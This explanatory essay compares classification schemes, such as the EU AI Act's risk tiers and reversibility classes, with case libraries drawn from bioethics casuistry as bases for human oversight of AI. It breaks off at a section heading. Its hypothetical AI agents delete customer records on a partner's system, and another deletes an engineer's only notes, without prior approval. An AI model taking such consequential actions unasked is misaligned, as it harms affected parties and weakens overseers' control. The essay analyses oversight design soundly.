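# Case libraries and taxonomies as the basis for AI oversight standards

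## What are case libraries, classification schemes and oversight standards?

Human oversight of AI means the arrangements that let people understand, approve, correct or stop what an AI system does, before, during or after it acts. An oversight standard is a published document that states what human oversight a situation requires, or what counts as enough. Most of these standards are based on a taxonomy, or classification scheme, which is a set of defined categories with rules for sorting systems or situations into them and duties attached to each category.

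Another way to write a standard is to start from past decisions. A worked case records the relevant facts of a situation, the decision someone reached and the reasons for it. A case library is a shared, indexed collection of worked cases that later decision-makers consult to settle new questions by comparing them with old ones. Courts in common-law countries reason in much the same way, and moral philosophers call this method casuistry.

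### What counts as human oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which an organisation assigns people to monitor an AI system and intervene when judgement, agreed criteria or the law call for it. Oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. It can happen on several timescales at once. In a hospital, a radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on one patient is overseeing the system in real time. A designer who tracks the system's accuracy over many scans and retrains it when accuracy falls is also overseeing it, as is a compliance officer who orders retraining after reading patient reports.

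Scholars disagree about what counts as oversight. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, use "control" for operational measures that prevent failures before or during use. They reserve "oversight" mainly for governance and review after the fact, and they complain that laws and risk frameworks blur the two. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) defines oversight by causal role. An overseer is outside the process that produces a decision and can intervene in it, whereas a person who must approve every decision is part of that process. On either view, compulsory approval before an AI system acts does not fit neatly under "oversight". Published standards mostly ignore the distinction and include approval, which is reasonable because the people who apply them want to know when to ask for it.

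The best-known legal requirement is the EU AI Act's *Article 14*. Providers of high-risk systems must build them so that people can understand their limits, monitor them, override their output and stop them safely. The article will apply to one group of these systems from December 2027 and to another from August 2028. Much of the supporting detail is still in draft. Part 3 of the *AI trustworthiness framework* from CEN/CENELEC, the European standards bodies, covers terminology, requirements and guidance for human oversight in any sector. A British draft appeared in July 2026 as BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). An international draft, ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), treats human oversight as a combination of human control and monitoring.

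Article 14 uses the word "effectively", but *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that it remains difficult to define when oversight is effective, or when an overseer understands a system well enough. A committee of the UK Parliament concluded in September 2026 that putting a person somewhere in an automated process does not by itself amount to meaningful involvement. In *Human rights in the loop*, Crick (2026) adds from an engineer's perspective that the reviewer needs permission, and the practical power, to act on an independent judgement in the time available.

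The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), includes an example of a working taxonomy. The framework covers AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks using software tools. One company it describes, Dayos, lets an agent handle internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether human review at each step was realistic. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, fell into a tier where the agent acts without an engineer and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the fault and an engineer must approve the fix. People handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes, without the agent.

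### What a worked case is, and what it is not

The US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) runs a case library. It set up a Board of Ethical Review in 1954 because engineers kept asking how its code of ethics applied to particular circumstances. According to NSPE's *New Ethics Case Studies Published*, the board published its first case in 1958, on questionable conduct in a hydroelectric project, and the catalogue has since grown to nearly 650 cases. The index, NSPE's *Board of Ethical Review Cases*, numbers the opinions and sorts them by subject. Like a taxonomy, a case library needs upkeep. The index carries a warning that opinions from before 1980 are included for historical purposes and may no longer be valid, because the code and the law have changed.

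One of the cases is directly about overseeing AI. An engineer used AI-assisted drafting tools to produce design documents and reviewed the result at a high level. The NSPE board considered whether this was ethical and whether the engineer owed the client any disclosure. In doing so, it addressed how closely a person must check an AI system's work, based on the facts of one case.

Several researchers have proposed case libraries for AI models themselves. *Case Repositories* (2023) gathered precedents with the help of experts, the public and language models, to inform how an AI system behaves. *Case Law Grounding* (2023) contrasts making judgements by applying abstract guidelines with making them by retrieving past cases and selecting the ones that apply. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), cases are attractive because people can often agree about a particular case while disagreeing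 about the principle behind it. These projects concern what a model should do, but the same reasoning applies to a library for human oversight, which would serve the people who decide when to step in.

Three kinds of document resemble worked cases but serve a different purpose. The closest is the incident report, which records what went wrong. Manheim and Homewood count accident and near-miss reporting as a form of oversight after the fact, and it is useful. But a report that an agent deleted the wrong files doesn't settle whether the agent should have needed approval. Later reviewers have no precedent to follow until someone decides that question and gives reasons.

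An illustrative example contains an answer but has no binding force of its own, because its writer made it up or chose it to explain a rule, and the rule wins if the two conflict. A schedule to Britain's Consumer Credit Act, for instance, gives examples of how the Act uses its terms, and *Consumer Credit Act 1974, Section 188* (1974) provides that the examples are not exhaustive and that any other provision prevails over them. The company stories in IMDA's framework are also illustrative, so nobody has to copy Dayos's tiers. A worked case, by contrast, carries some weight in later decisions, though how much varies greatly between institutions.

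The third document is the safety case, which is the easiest to confuse with a case in a case library because they share the word "case". A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) divides one into claims, arguments and evidence. A developer might claim that a model lacks some dangerous capability, offer test results as evidence, and argue from the results to the claim. A safety case is advocacy for one system, written before anyone has ruled on it, but a regulator's reasoned decision to accept or reject the argument could enter a case library as a worked case.

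### An example: deleting customer records

Suppose an AI agent tidying a company's customer records proposes to delete 2,000 entries, some of them on a partner company's system. The deletions can be undone for 30 days. Must a person approve them first?

With a taxonomy, the reviewer looks for the category. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, offer one made for such questions, with five classes running from R0 (no effect) to R4 (irreversible). An action belongs in R1, "restorable", if it meets three conditions:

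- a full record of the earlier state exists;
- the party the agent acts for can restore that state without anyone else's help;
- no outsider has seen the change or acted on it.

The suggested duty for R1 is to act and then notify. Entries on the company's own system probably belong in R1. If restoring the others would require help from the partner's staff, those entries belong in R3, "hard to recover", where the agent must ask every time. The highest class that applies governs the whole action, so a person would have to approve deleting all 2,000.

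Under a different taxonomy, the decision can depend on a different fact. IMDA suggests human approval for permanently deleting data, but this deletion is not permanent for the first 30 days. It also suggests approval when an agent reaches a system outside its work scope, so the need for approval here depends on whether the company ever assigned the agent to tidy the partner's system.

With a case library, the reviewer looks for the most similar past cases. Suppose there are two. In the first, an agent removed 500 duplicate entries from its own company's database, and the reviewers required no prior approval because the company could repair any mistake itself. In the second, an agent wanted to correct addresses in a supplier's ordering system. The change was easy to reverse, but the reviewers required approval because an error would harm the supplier, which had had no say. The new proposal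 is reversible, like the first case, but affects someone else's system, like the second. The reason given in the second case fully applies to the partner's entries, so a person must approve deleting those. The agent may delete the rest and report it afterwards. The reviewer then writes up the decision and adds it to the library as a third case.

The two methods give the same result for the partner's entries but different results for the others. That difference would disappear if an agent submitted the deletion as two separate actions, because the taxonomy would then assign two classes and match the library.

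Reviewers can also disagree about which class applies. Sufi rated a sample of software tools that he and Waghmare had already given draft labels, and they report that 75 of 148 ratings matched those labels. Some of the disagreement came from assumptions about who might observe a change and who could carry out the recovery, both of which matter in the deletion example. The match rate is weak evidence about the taxonomy because a single rater mostly approved an AI system's suggestions in batches. Waghmare and Sufi do not treat it as a measure of independent agreement, which requires at least two people judging separately.

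### Measuring agreement between judges

Two reviewers might each decide which of the same 100 AI systems need a person's approval. If each marks 20 and they agree on 80 of the 100, then both marked the same 10 systems, each marked 10 that the other did not, and neither marked the remaining 70.

| | Second reviewer: approval | Second reviewer: no approval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer: approval | 10 | 10 | 20 |
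| First reviewer: no approval | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Agreement of 80% sounds respectable. But most of it concerns systems that neither reviewer thought worth flagging, and two people who flagged 20 systems each at random would also agree most of the time. Kappa, a measure that goes back to the psychologist Jacob Cohen, subtracts that chance agreement. To find it, as *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* sets out, one multiplies the two judges' shares for each category and adds the products. Both would say "approval" by chance in 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04 of cases, and both would say "no approval" in 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64, which makes 0.68. Then:

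kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) / 0.32 = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. These reviewers achieved a little over a third of the agreement available beyond chance. This is a fairer measure than 80% because, as the table shows, both reviewers flagged only 10 of the 30 systems that at least one of them flagged.

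Researchers often describe kappa values in words. *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a study of how consistently doctors classify shoulder fractures, uses a scale on which 0.375 is "fair" and 0.6 is "moderate", although it describes the bands as arbitrary. *An Active Learning Approach for Rapid Characterization of Endothelial Cells*, however, reports that researchers generally regard 0.6 and above as substantial.

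The more serious problem is that kappa depends on how common each answer is. If the reviewers had each flagged 50 systems and still agreed on 80, chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa would rise to 0.6. Comparing kappas from studies with very different mixes of cases is therefore risky. Kappa also depends on how chance is defined. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* describes a version that treats chance as each judge tossing a fair coin, which also gives the original 80 agreements a kappa of 0.6. A high kappa does not prove good judgement, because two reviewers who share a blind spot will agree very well.

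### Six points of comparison

Kappa relates most directly to *consistency*, which means that situations with no important differences get the same decision, whoever is deciding. Five other qualities matter in choosing between a taxonomy and a case library, and they can conflict.

*Fit to new situations* is how good the answer is when something unforeseen happens. Waghmare and Sufi's scheme puts any unrecognised action in R4, so the agent may not take it alone, which is cautious but crude. Their experiments also showed that the effect of a familiar action can vary by browser. When an agent closed a browser tab and reopened it, unsaved text in a plain text box came back in the Chromium and Firefox set-ups they tested but not in Safari, so a single label for "close tab" would be wrong in at least one of these browsers.

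*Predictability* is whether people outside the panel can tell in advance what it will decide. A company designing the record-tidying agent wants to know, before building it, whether it will have to pay someone to approve deletions. A perfectly consistent panel could still leave the company guessing if it kept its past decisions private or described them in too little detail to compare.

*Cost* includes drafting the categories or writing up the cases, and the staff time each decision takes. IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded agent runs that involved no attack, and their main set of rules would have triggered 1,904 requests for human approval. People who face that many requests may start approving them without reading them.

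*Openness to challenge* is whether someone affected by a decision can see the reason for it and argue against it where the objection can affect the outcome. Crick makes this one of three tests of meaningful human involvement and insists that the operator is not the only person who matters. In the deletion example, the partner company and a customer whose record disappears also have an interest in the answer.

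*Resistance to drift* is the hardest to observe in any single decision. A standard drifts when a series of small decisions gradually changes it without anyone choosing the end point. Reviewers who let an agent delete 500 entries without approval may later allow 2,000 because it seems close enough, and then 10,000. Users of a taxonomy can also drift, by interpreting "restorable" a little more broadly each year while its written definition stays the same.

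## How do classification schemes decide how much human oversight AI needs?

Some classification schemes sort AI systems, usually by purpose or potential harm, while others sort types of oversight by what the person does and when. The EU AI Act is the main working example of a scheme that sorts systems, and nearly all its provisions on human oversight depend on whether a system is classified as "high-risk".

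### How the EU AI Act sorts systems

The Act has four tiers, shown as a pyramid in *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service. The top tier is banned practices, such as supplying a system meant to produce intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. High-risk systems come next, and companies may sell and use them only if they meet a list of requirements, including human oversight. Systems in the third tier are subject to transparency duties, such as marking AI-generated content, and the Act does not regulate the rest. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models and classifies them by capability.

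The European Commission's *Article 6*, an online copy of the classification rules, gives two ways for an AI system to count as high-risk. The first applies if the system is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and the product also needs a third-party conformity assessment. AI software in a medical device could qualify this way. The second applies to uses listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The list is exhaustive, so a use in one of these areas that Annex III does not mention is not high-risk by this route.

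A system on the list can still escape if it does not materially influence decisions and meets any one of four conditions in Article 6(3):

- it performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade applied for;
- it improves the result of work a person has already finished, for instance by flagging contradictions in it;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review;
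- it prepares for an assessment, for instance by finding the legal provisions an official will need.

A system that profiles people, meaning it automatically processes personal data to evaluate someone's characteristics or behaviour, cannot be exempt from the high-risk tier. The provider, which is the company that develops the system or puts its name to it, judges whether an exemption applies. According to the European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026), nobody separately assesses how risky the system is. A provider that meets none of the conditions for exemption therefore cannot avoid the high-risk tier by showing that its product is harmless.

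Under the draft guidelines, a system does not qualify for a lower tier just because a person checks everything it produces. Annex III classifies systems by intended purpose, and software for ranking job applicants has the same purpose whether or not a recruiter reads the ranking. The Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems. If promising oversight were enough to leave that tier, a company could appoint a nominal reviewer and then have no duty under Article 14 to make the review effective.

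Human involvement can still matter as evidence of what the system does. A tool that gives an official the relevant statutes may count as preparatory, because it leaves the assessment to the official. A tool that recommends how to decide the case does not count as preparatory, even if the official makes the final decision.

### What a high-risk system owes its overseers

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to enable overseers to monitor, override and stop it. The provider must also enable them to interpret the system's output correctly and to stay aware of the temptation to rely on it too much. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer (the organisation using the system) to put in place, or do both.

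The taxonomy establishes whether a system needs human oversight much more clearly than how much it needs. Oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", but a system's category doesn't specify how much oversight that requires. The only exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, where the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

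Technical standards are supposed to supply the missing detail, and a provider that follows one is legally presumed to comply. But the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to the European Parliament's briefing, by October 2026 they had published only one harmonised standard under the Act, on quality management.

The delay is one reason the EU postponed the high-risk rules. An amending law of July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems on the product route now have until 2 August 2028, a year later than before. If one unit of a model lawfully reached the market before the relevant deadline, the provider may generally keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design.

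Under this scheme, the agent that plans to delete 2,000 customer records is not high-risk if its maker sells it only for tidying such records, because that is not an Annex III use and the agent is not a safety component. Article 14 therefore requires no human oversight, whether the agent deletes 20 records or 2 million. The 30 days in which someone could undo the deletion and the partner company's interest don't affect the classification either.

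If the records are instead documents in visa applications, the exemptions become relevant, because Annex III covers systems that help officials examine these applications. The Act lists detecting duplicates as an example of a narrow procedural task, and the European Commission's draft would let a tool mark exact duplicates in visa files as long as it does not hide or filter out documents. An agent that only marked the 2,000 entries could therefore stay outside the tier, but one that deleted them probably could not.

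### In the loop, on the loop, and other labels

Schemes that classify the oversight itself usually use the metaphor of a loop. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) gives the common meanings. A human *in* the loop takes an active part in the system's operation, while a human *on* the loop (some writers say *over* the loop) supervises and steps in only when necessary. If humans are *out of* the loop, the system runs without their direct intervention. A human *in command* makes the high-level decisions about how the system works.

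The labels "in the loop" and "on the loop" blur an important difference in the person's causal role, which *Constitutive vs. Corrective* illustrates with an influential scale of automation. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if a person approves. At level 6, it gives the person a limited time to veto the suggestion and goes ahead if there is no veto. On the scale, this is one more step up in machine authority, but the person's role has changed in kind. If the person falls asleep, the computer does nothing at level 5 but acts anyway at level 6. The paper calls a person whose approval is necessary a "gate" and a person who can only intervene a "switch", and proposes keeping "in the loop" for gates and "on the loop" for switches.

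People can be involved in overseeing an AI system at different times. In *synchronous* involvement, a person can intervene before a particular output takes effect, even hours after the system produced it. In *asynchronous* involvement, someone reviews the logs afterwards and changes how the system will behave in future. In *anticipatory* involvement, people set limits in advance and revise them from experience. Setting limits may still work for AI agents that act too fast or too often for anyone to follow.

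A person who serves as a gate is not necessarily an overseer, because a gate can click "approve" on everything. On this account, an overseer must have prepared for the role and be able to reduce risk substantially. One person can do both jobs, like a driver who picks the destination and also watches the self-driving system. However, people who help run a process may find it hard to view it critically, and the paper suggests adding an independent overseer who looks at overall patterns.

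Chiodo and colleagues sort the same arrangements differently, using an idea from computability theory. They treat the person as an "oracle", a source of answers that a program consults as it runs, and count the consultations in which the answer can change the result. Stopping the process does not count as a change. An arrangement with no such consultations is "trivial monitoring". An arrangement with exactly one, whose answer becomes the output, is "endpoint action". An arrangement that allows more than one, with no fixed limit, is an "involved interaction".

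The two schemes can be compared on the record-deletion agent:

| Arrangement for the 2,000 deletions | *Constitutive vs. Corrective* | Chiodo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agent waits for a yes or no to the whole batch | Gate, in the loop | Trivial monitoring |
| Agent waits while a person picks which entries to delete | Gate, in the loop | Endpoint action |
| Agent cannot finish without repeated decisions from a person on doubtful entries | Gate, in the loop | Involved interaction |
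| Agent deletes after 24 hours unless someone stops it | Switch, on the loop | Trivial monitoring |

The two schemes disagree most about the simplest arrangement, in which a person approves or rejects the whole batch. Under the causal taxonomy, the approver is indispensable because no record is deleted without approval. For Chiodo and colleagues, the approver has the weakest role because the only choice is between the agent's list and nothing. Both observations are correct, so if a standard required only "a human in the loop", a company could not tell whether it meant that a person must approve the action or that the person must have more options than yes or no.

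The 30-day restore period is also a problem for the causal taxonomy. If the agent deletes the entries at once and a manager checks the log a week later, the check is synchronous or asynchronous depending on whether the deletion takes effect when the records vanish from the screen or when nobody can restore them. Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem. A route planner that asks a driver 20 yes-or-no questions looks like an involved interaction, but the driver could in principle get the same route by choosing once from a list of 2<sup>20</sup> (about a million) options, which would be an endpoint action. It is also hard to prove that a system doesn't ignore the answers people give it.

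Even with these problems solved, the labels would only describe an oversight arrangement. The company couldn't use them to decide whether deleting 2,000 records calls for a gate, a switch or neither. A standard needs a separate rule for that. Waghmare and Sufi, for example, attach "act and notify" or "ask every time" to classes of action.

### The case for categories

The best reason to write a standard in categories is that people can know their duties before they act. The AI Act makes a provider classify its system before putting it on the market, when it is cheapest to add a stop function or a screen that explains the output. A case library can offer the same advance notice only if it already contains a case similar enough to the new system.

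Categories are also meant to ensure equal treatment. A high-risk classification under Annex III has the same effect in every EU country, so rival makers of recruitment software should face the same duties wherever in the EU they sell it. A small firm should not fare worse than a large one because it argued its case less skilfully.

They also make auditing easier. A provider that claims an exemption must write down what the system is for, why it would otherwise be high-risk, which condition exempts it and why, and why it does no profiling. The provider must also register the system in an EU database, a requirement the Omnibus simplified but kept. An inspector can ask for the written assessment and test each answer without reconstructing a long comparison with earlier decisions.

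Finally, categories apply to situations that nobody has yet encountered. Under the AI Act, a system that scores job candidates in a new way is high-risk from the day its maker offers it for recruitment, even if there has never been a dispute about a similar product. A new case library cannot do this because it starts almost empty. The Act's list can also go out of date, but the law provides for an annual review, and the Commission can add uses that meet certain conditions.

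### Can people tell which category a system is in?

All these advantages depend on assessors being able to find the right category. In 2023 appliedAI, a German organisation that promotes the use of AI in business, tried to classify 106 business AI systems under the draft Act and could not classify 40% of them. It put 18% in the high-risk tier and 42% below it, so the share of high-risk systems in the sample could have been anything from 18% to 58%.

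That survey is out of date, because the final text differs from the draft and the Commission has since written guidance, but the difficulty remains. The European Union conceded in the Omnibus that the Act's definition of "safety component" had not been clear enough for providers to determine whether their systems met it. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *European Commission publishes long-awaited guidelines on high-risk AI systems* (2026), the draft guidelines take 167 pages to explain which systems are in the high-risk tier. They leave the duties to later guidance.

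The appliedAI figures measure doubt, not disagreement between assessors. An assessor can feel certain about a system and still put it in a different tier from the next assessor. Waghmare and Sufi's check used a single rater, so it cannot show how often that happens either. Categories are meant to ensure equal treatment, but without results from independent assessors, it is unclear whether people apply them consistently.

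### Systems on the wrong side of the line

Even if every assessor agreed on how to apply a category, it could still cover the wrong systems. *Over-inclusion* means that it covers systems that do not need the duties it imposes. According to the Omnibus, the old definition of "safety component" risked this by extending the high-risk tier further than the risks justified. The amended definition covers components meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, and components whose failure would endanger them. Functions that only assist the user, improve performance or add convenience do not count as safety functions.

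*Under-inclusion* is the opposite error. Annex III lists credit scoring of individuals, but the European Commission's draft leaves out a system that assesses a business owner's creditworthiness to back a loan to the owner's company, because the company is the main beneficiary. A mistake in the assessment could hurt the owner just as badly. Similarly, an accounting firm that uses AI to detect money laundering, as the law requires, is acting on its own behalf and falls outside the law-enforcement category. There are reasons for both exclusions, but neither closely matches the size of the possible harm. The deletion agent, which could do real damage to a partner company, is another example of under-inclusion.

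When one category costs more to comply with than another, companies have a reason to describe their products so that they fall into the cheaper one. Classification under the Act depends on the purpose the provider intends, and under the draft guidelines that intention is judged from everything the provider publishes, including instructions, advertising, sales material and technical documents. The European Commission writes in the chapter on general principles that a sentence in the terms of service excluding high-risk uses is not enough if the rest of the material promotes them. If a provider presents a general-purpose system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system counts as high-risk.

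Other rules in the draft close off other manoeuvres:

- A provider cannot split a high-risk system into harmless-looking modules, because the Commission would assess linked parts, including cooperating AI agents, as a whole.
- Renaming does not help either. Hogan Lovells gives the example of emotion recognition, where a provider cannot escape by claiming to detect an "angry attitude" instead of an angry emotion.
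- A customer who takes a system outside the tier and gives it a high-risk purpose can become subject to the provider's duties.

Market surveillance authorities can also fine a provider that misclassifies a system to avoid the rules. The threat of a fine matters because the provider makes the initial classification itself.

These measures should make the classification harder to game, but they also widen the high-risk category. Hogan Lovells calls the treatment of general-purpose systems "a very significant expansion" of the high-risk rules. Another law firm, DLA Piper (2026), reads it as a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, and warns that this presumption may be hard to rebut. Two agents that would delete the same 2,000 records can therefore be treated differently because of how they are marketed. If one company sells its agent only for tidying customer databases, Article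 14 does not apply. If another advertises its agent for any office task, including recruitment, it may have to design the whole product for effective human oversight, even for customers who only use it on their address lists.

The measures against gaming also make classification depend more on judgment, because someone has to decide whether a product's "overall presentation" promotes a forbidden use, or whether a module is "genuinely separable" from the system around it. No definition can settle these questions in advance for every product, which is partly why the draft guidelines include so many practical examples.

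## How does case-based ethics reach a judgement, and what do its critics say?

The draft guidelines on the EU AI Act start from definitions and use examples to explain them, while casuists start with cases whose answers people already accept and build general rules from them. Casuistry has had a bad reputation for centuries. The philosopher John Arras writes in *Methods in bioethics* (2017) that it developed from the early Middle Ages as a way to apply religious commandments to particular situations. At its best, in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, it produced a perceptive literature on lying, usury and revenge, but by the late seventeenth century it had become hair-splitting for personal convenience. The philosophers Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin revived it for medical ethics in the 1980s.

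### Why bioethicists went back to cases

The dominant method in bioethics at the time was principlism, which Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out in a 1979 textbook. They proposed four principles: respect for autonomy, beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. None has automatic priority, so the decision-maker must weigh them when they conflict. Some critics wanted more theory. According to *AI Ethics beyond Principles*, Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert objected that the four principles only name things to think about and do not guide action. The paper presents the dispute as instructive for AI ethics, which also relies heavily on lists of principles.

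More theory would not have helped the people who had to decide. Arras, in *Principles and Particularity* (1994), describes two ways a theorist could try to help a hospital. The theorist could report that a Kantian would do X and a utilitarian would do Y, but this doesn't help a nurse who has never chosen between the two theories. Or the theorist could try to prove one theory correct and then apply it, but philosophers have been trying to find such a proof for more than two thousand years without success.

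Jonsen and Toulmin's main evidence for an alternative was a US national commission on research with human participants. Jonsen was a member and Toulmin was a consultant. The commissioners had different religious and philosophical views. They began with clear examples of harm, cruelty, fairness and generosity and moved gradually to harder ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Bioethics* (2010), they often agreed on contentious matters such as research on prisoners and children, although they would never have agreed on their deepest reasons. In *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988), Jonsen and Toulmin recall that the only thing the commissioners could not agree on was why they agreed. The commissioners wrote down their principles in the Belmont Report only after they had settled the issues.

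This account comes from two insiders who were promoting a method, and it cannot show that a commission working from principles would have failed. But others have had the same experience. Members of a New York State task force on surrogate parenting held competing theories of what was wrong with surrogacy, yet they could all accept that a surrogacy contract was a form of selling babies, which was enough agreement for their practical task.

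### A hospital case, step by step

Arras gives an example from a neonatal intensive care unit. Robert Johnson was born at 28 weeks, and his twin brother died soon afterwards. Robert weighed 2.6 pounds at birth and only 6.6 pounds ten months later. He had needed a ventilator, had suffered a brain haemorrhage, strokes and seizures, and could not absorb enough food. A surgeon spent two hours trying to insert a line to feed him through a vein, then gave up. The staff felt that they were torturing him for no good reason. His father asked whether Robert would play football, and both parents insisted that the staff do everything possible.

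Staff can start with a chart that Jonsen designed with the physician Mark Siegler and the lawyer William Winslade. The version in the University of Washington's *Bioethics Tools* has four topics, which staff review in the same order every time, although none outranks the others. For Robert it might look like this:

| Topic | What staff consider | Robert's case |
|---|---|---|
| Medical indications | Diagnosis, prognosis, what treatment can achieve | Damaged brain, failing lungs and gut; attempts to feed him have failed |
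| Patient preferences | What the patient wants, or who may speak for him | He cannot have any; his parents want full treatment |
| Quality of life | The life the patient can expect, and who is judging it | Frequent painful procedures, with little prospect of going home |
| Contextual features | Family, law, money, the institution | Parents hoping for a miracle; staff in distress |

The chart organizes the facts but does not produce a decision. *Casuistry as methodology in clinical ethics* (Jonsen, 1991) describes three operations that produce one: morphology, taxonomy and kinetics.

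Morphology is the study of the case's structure. The casuist separates the circumstances (who, what, where, when, how much) from the maxims, which *Ethical issues in epidemiologic research and public health practice* describes as short, rule-like sayings such as "tell the truth". A complete argument has a claim about what to do, the circumstances that support it, a maxim that connects them, and some more general idea behind the maxim. In Robert's case, the maxim that parents should normally make medical decisions for their children conflicts with the maxim that doctors need not offer futile treatment.

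Taxonomy, in Jonsen's sense, means placing a case in a series of similar ones that starts from a paradigm case. At one end of the series for Robert is the ordinary situation in which sensible, well-meaning parents choose and the doctors comply. At the other end is a case the same unit had decided several years earlier, involving a baby with trisomy 18, a fatal chromosomal disorder, and intestines outside the body. The parents demanded surgery because they believed it was God's will, but the whole team agreed to refuse because the operation would have been painful and futile. Robert's condition was different, but the team thought the similarities mattered more. His treatment was also futile and extremely hard on him, so his case belonged near the trisomy case, where the parents' wishes do not settle the matter.

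Kinetics is the way one case shifts judgement about others. Unusual circumstances can turn a marginal case into a new paradigm. The trisomy baby's case, for example, began as an exception to parental authority and became a standard for judging later exceptions. Robert's case then extended that standard from a single operation to months of intensive care.

A new case can also change what people think an old one was about. Karen Quinlan, the patient in a famous American case about ending treatment, was in a persistent vegetative state and on a ventilator. Claire Conroy, a later patient, had severe dementia and a feeding tube. Quinlan's case supported removing Conroy's tube if what mattered in it was a bleak prognosis and treatment that did more harm than good, but not if what mattered was the ventilator or the vegetative state. After Conroy's case, anyone using Quinlan's had to say which reading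 they meant.

### Which gives way, the category or the case?

Casuists sort cases too, so they cannot claim to do without categories. Their categories differ from those of a classification scheme like the AI Act's because people agree on some cases first and group them afterwards, leaving the boundaries of the group open.

According to Arras, casuists hold that if an attractive principle gives the wrong answer in a paradigm case, that is usually a good reason to drop the principle. People are far more certain that the Nazi doctors' hypothermia experiments were wrong than they are of any theory that explains why.

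Suppose an AI agent deletes an engineer's only working notes an hour before a deadline. The company can restore them the next day, so under Waghmare and Sufi's scheme the deletion might count as "restorable", and the agent would only have to report it. Everyone who looks at the incident thinks the agent should have asked first. A reviewer bound by the scheme must keep applying the category until its owner amends it, whereas a casuist would keep that judgement and narrow the category, starting with this case.

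Casuists disagree about how much authority this leaves to general rules. For Toulmin, principles only summarise decisions that people have already reached on other grounds. Jonsen gave principles a larger role, holding that a paradigm case is one where a principle applies with special clarity, and that the casuist uses that principle to decide which features of later cases matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says casuistry needs direction, as an engine needs a steering wheel.

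Jonsen's version is more convincing. The team could not have chosen the trisomy baby as a comparison for Robert without already believing that futility and suffering mattered more than, say, the two babies' weight. Arras is similarly moderate, holding that principles come from cases and then guide decisions about new ones. He points out that Beauchamp and Childress came to accept much the same view. Both camps now adjust principles and judgements about cases until they fit together, a process that the philosopher John Rawls called reflective equilibrium.

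That convergence removes most of the disagreement in academic discussion. But an oversight standard still has to specify what a reviewer should do when a category and a similar past case support different judgements and there is no time to revise either.

### Who chooses and describes the cases?

A method that starts from cases depends on whoever supplies them. The philosopher Loretta Kopelman has criticised case methods as open to bias for this reason. Arras notes that health professionals and policymakers put most problems on the bioethics agenda, and that feminist critics have found whole subjects missing from it, such as the unequal treatment of women as patients and sexist divisions of hospital work. A library for AI oversight that took its cases from the companies running the systems would probably have similar gaps, because a person harmed by an automated decision may not know there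 was anything to report.

How a case is described matters as much as which case is chosen. Arras tells one case twice. In the short version, a drug user with HIV and drug-resistant tuberculosis keeps leaving his hospital room, and the staff want to know whether they may lock him in. Told this way, the case looks like a conflict between his liberty and everyone else's safety.

In the longer version, the hospital had promised him a television and a telephone, and when neither worked he went to look for them. His room was cold and blankets were scarce. Nurses took his clothes to stop him wandering, and a guard handcuffed his hands and feet to the bed. The doctor in charge was pregnant, had no protective mask and had never spoken to him. He refused one drug when it was given as a painful injection but accepted it through a vein. The danger of infection is just as real in this version, and after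 four weeks the man was pulling out his drips. But a reader also wants to know what the hospital owed its patient and its staff.

Richard Zaner, another ethicist, objects to sorting cases into types. *Phenomenology, Saudi Arabia, and an argument for the standardization of clinical ethics* illustrates the worry with a consultant who decides, before meeting anyone, that this will be a futility case and that they know how to handle such cases. Zaner would have consultants ask questions until the people involved find a way forward they can accept. This is good advice for a bedside conversation but less useful for a standard, which has to produce decisions that strangers can rely on.

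Casuists can reply that their rivals have the same problem, since nobody can apply a principle or a category before someone has described the facts. Arras's remedy is long case reports that include the views of nurses, social workers and others as well as the doctor's. Publishing the library also helps, because outsiders could notice that every case came from software vendors, or that the reasons for a decision left out a fact in the case description. They would still miss any fact that nobody wrote down, so the objection still applies to a published library, though less strongly. The obvious precaution is to let affected people submit cases and add their own accounts.

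### Does the method need a consensus that isn't there?

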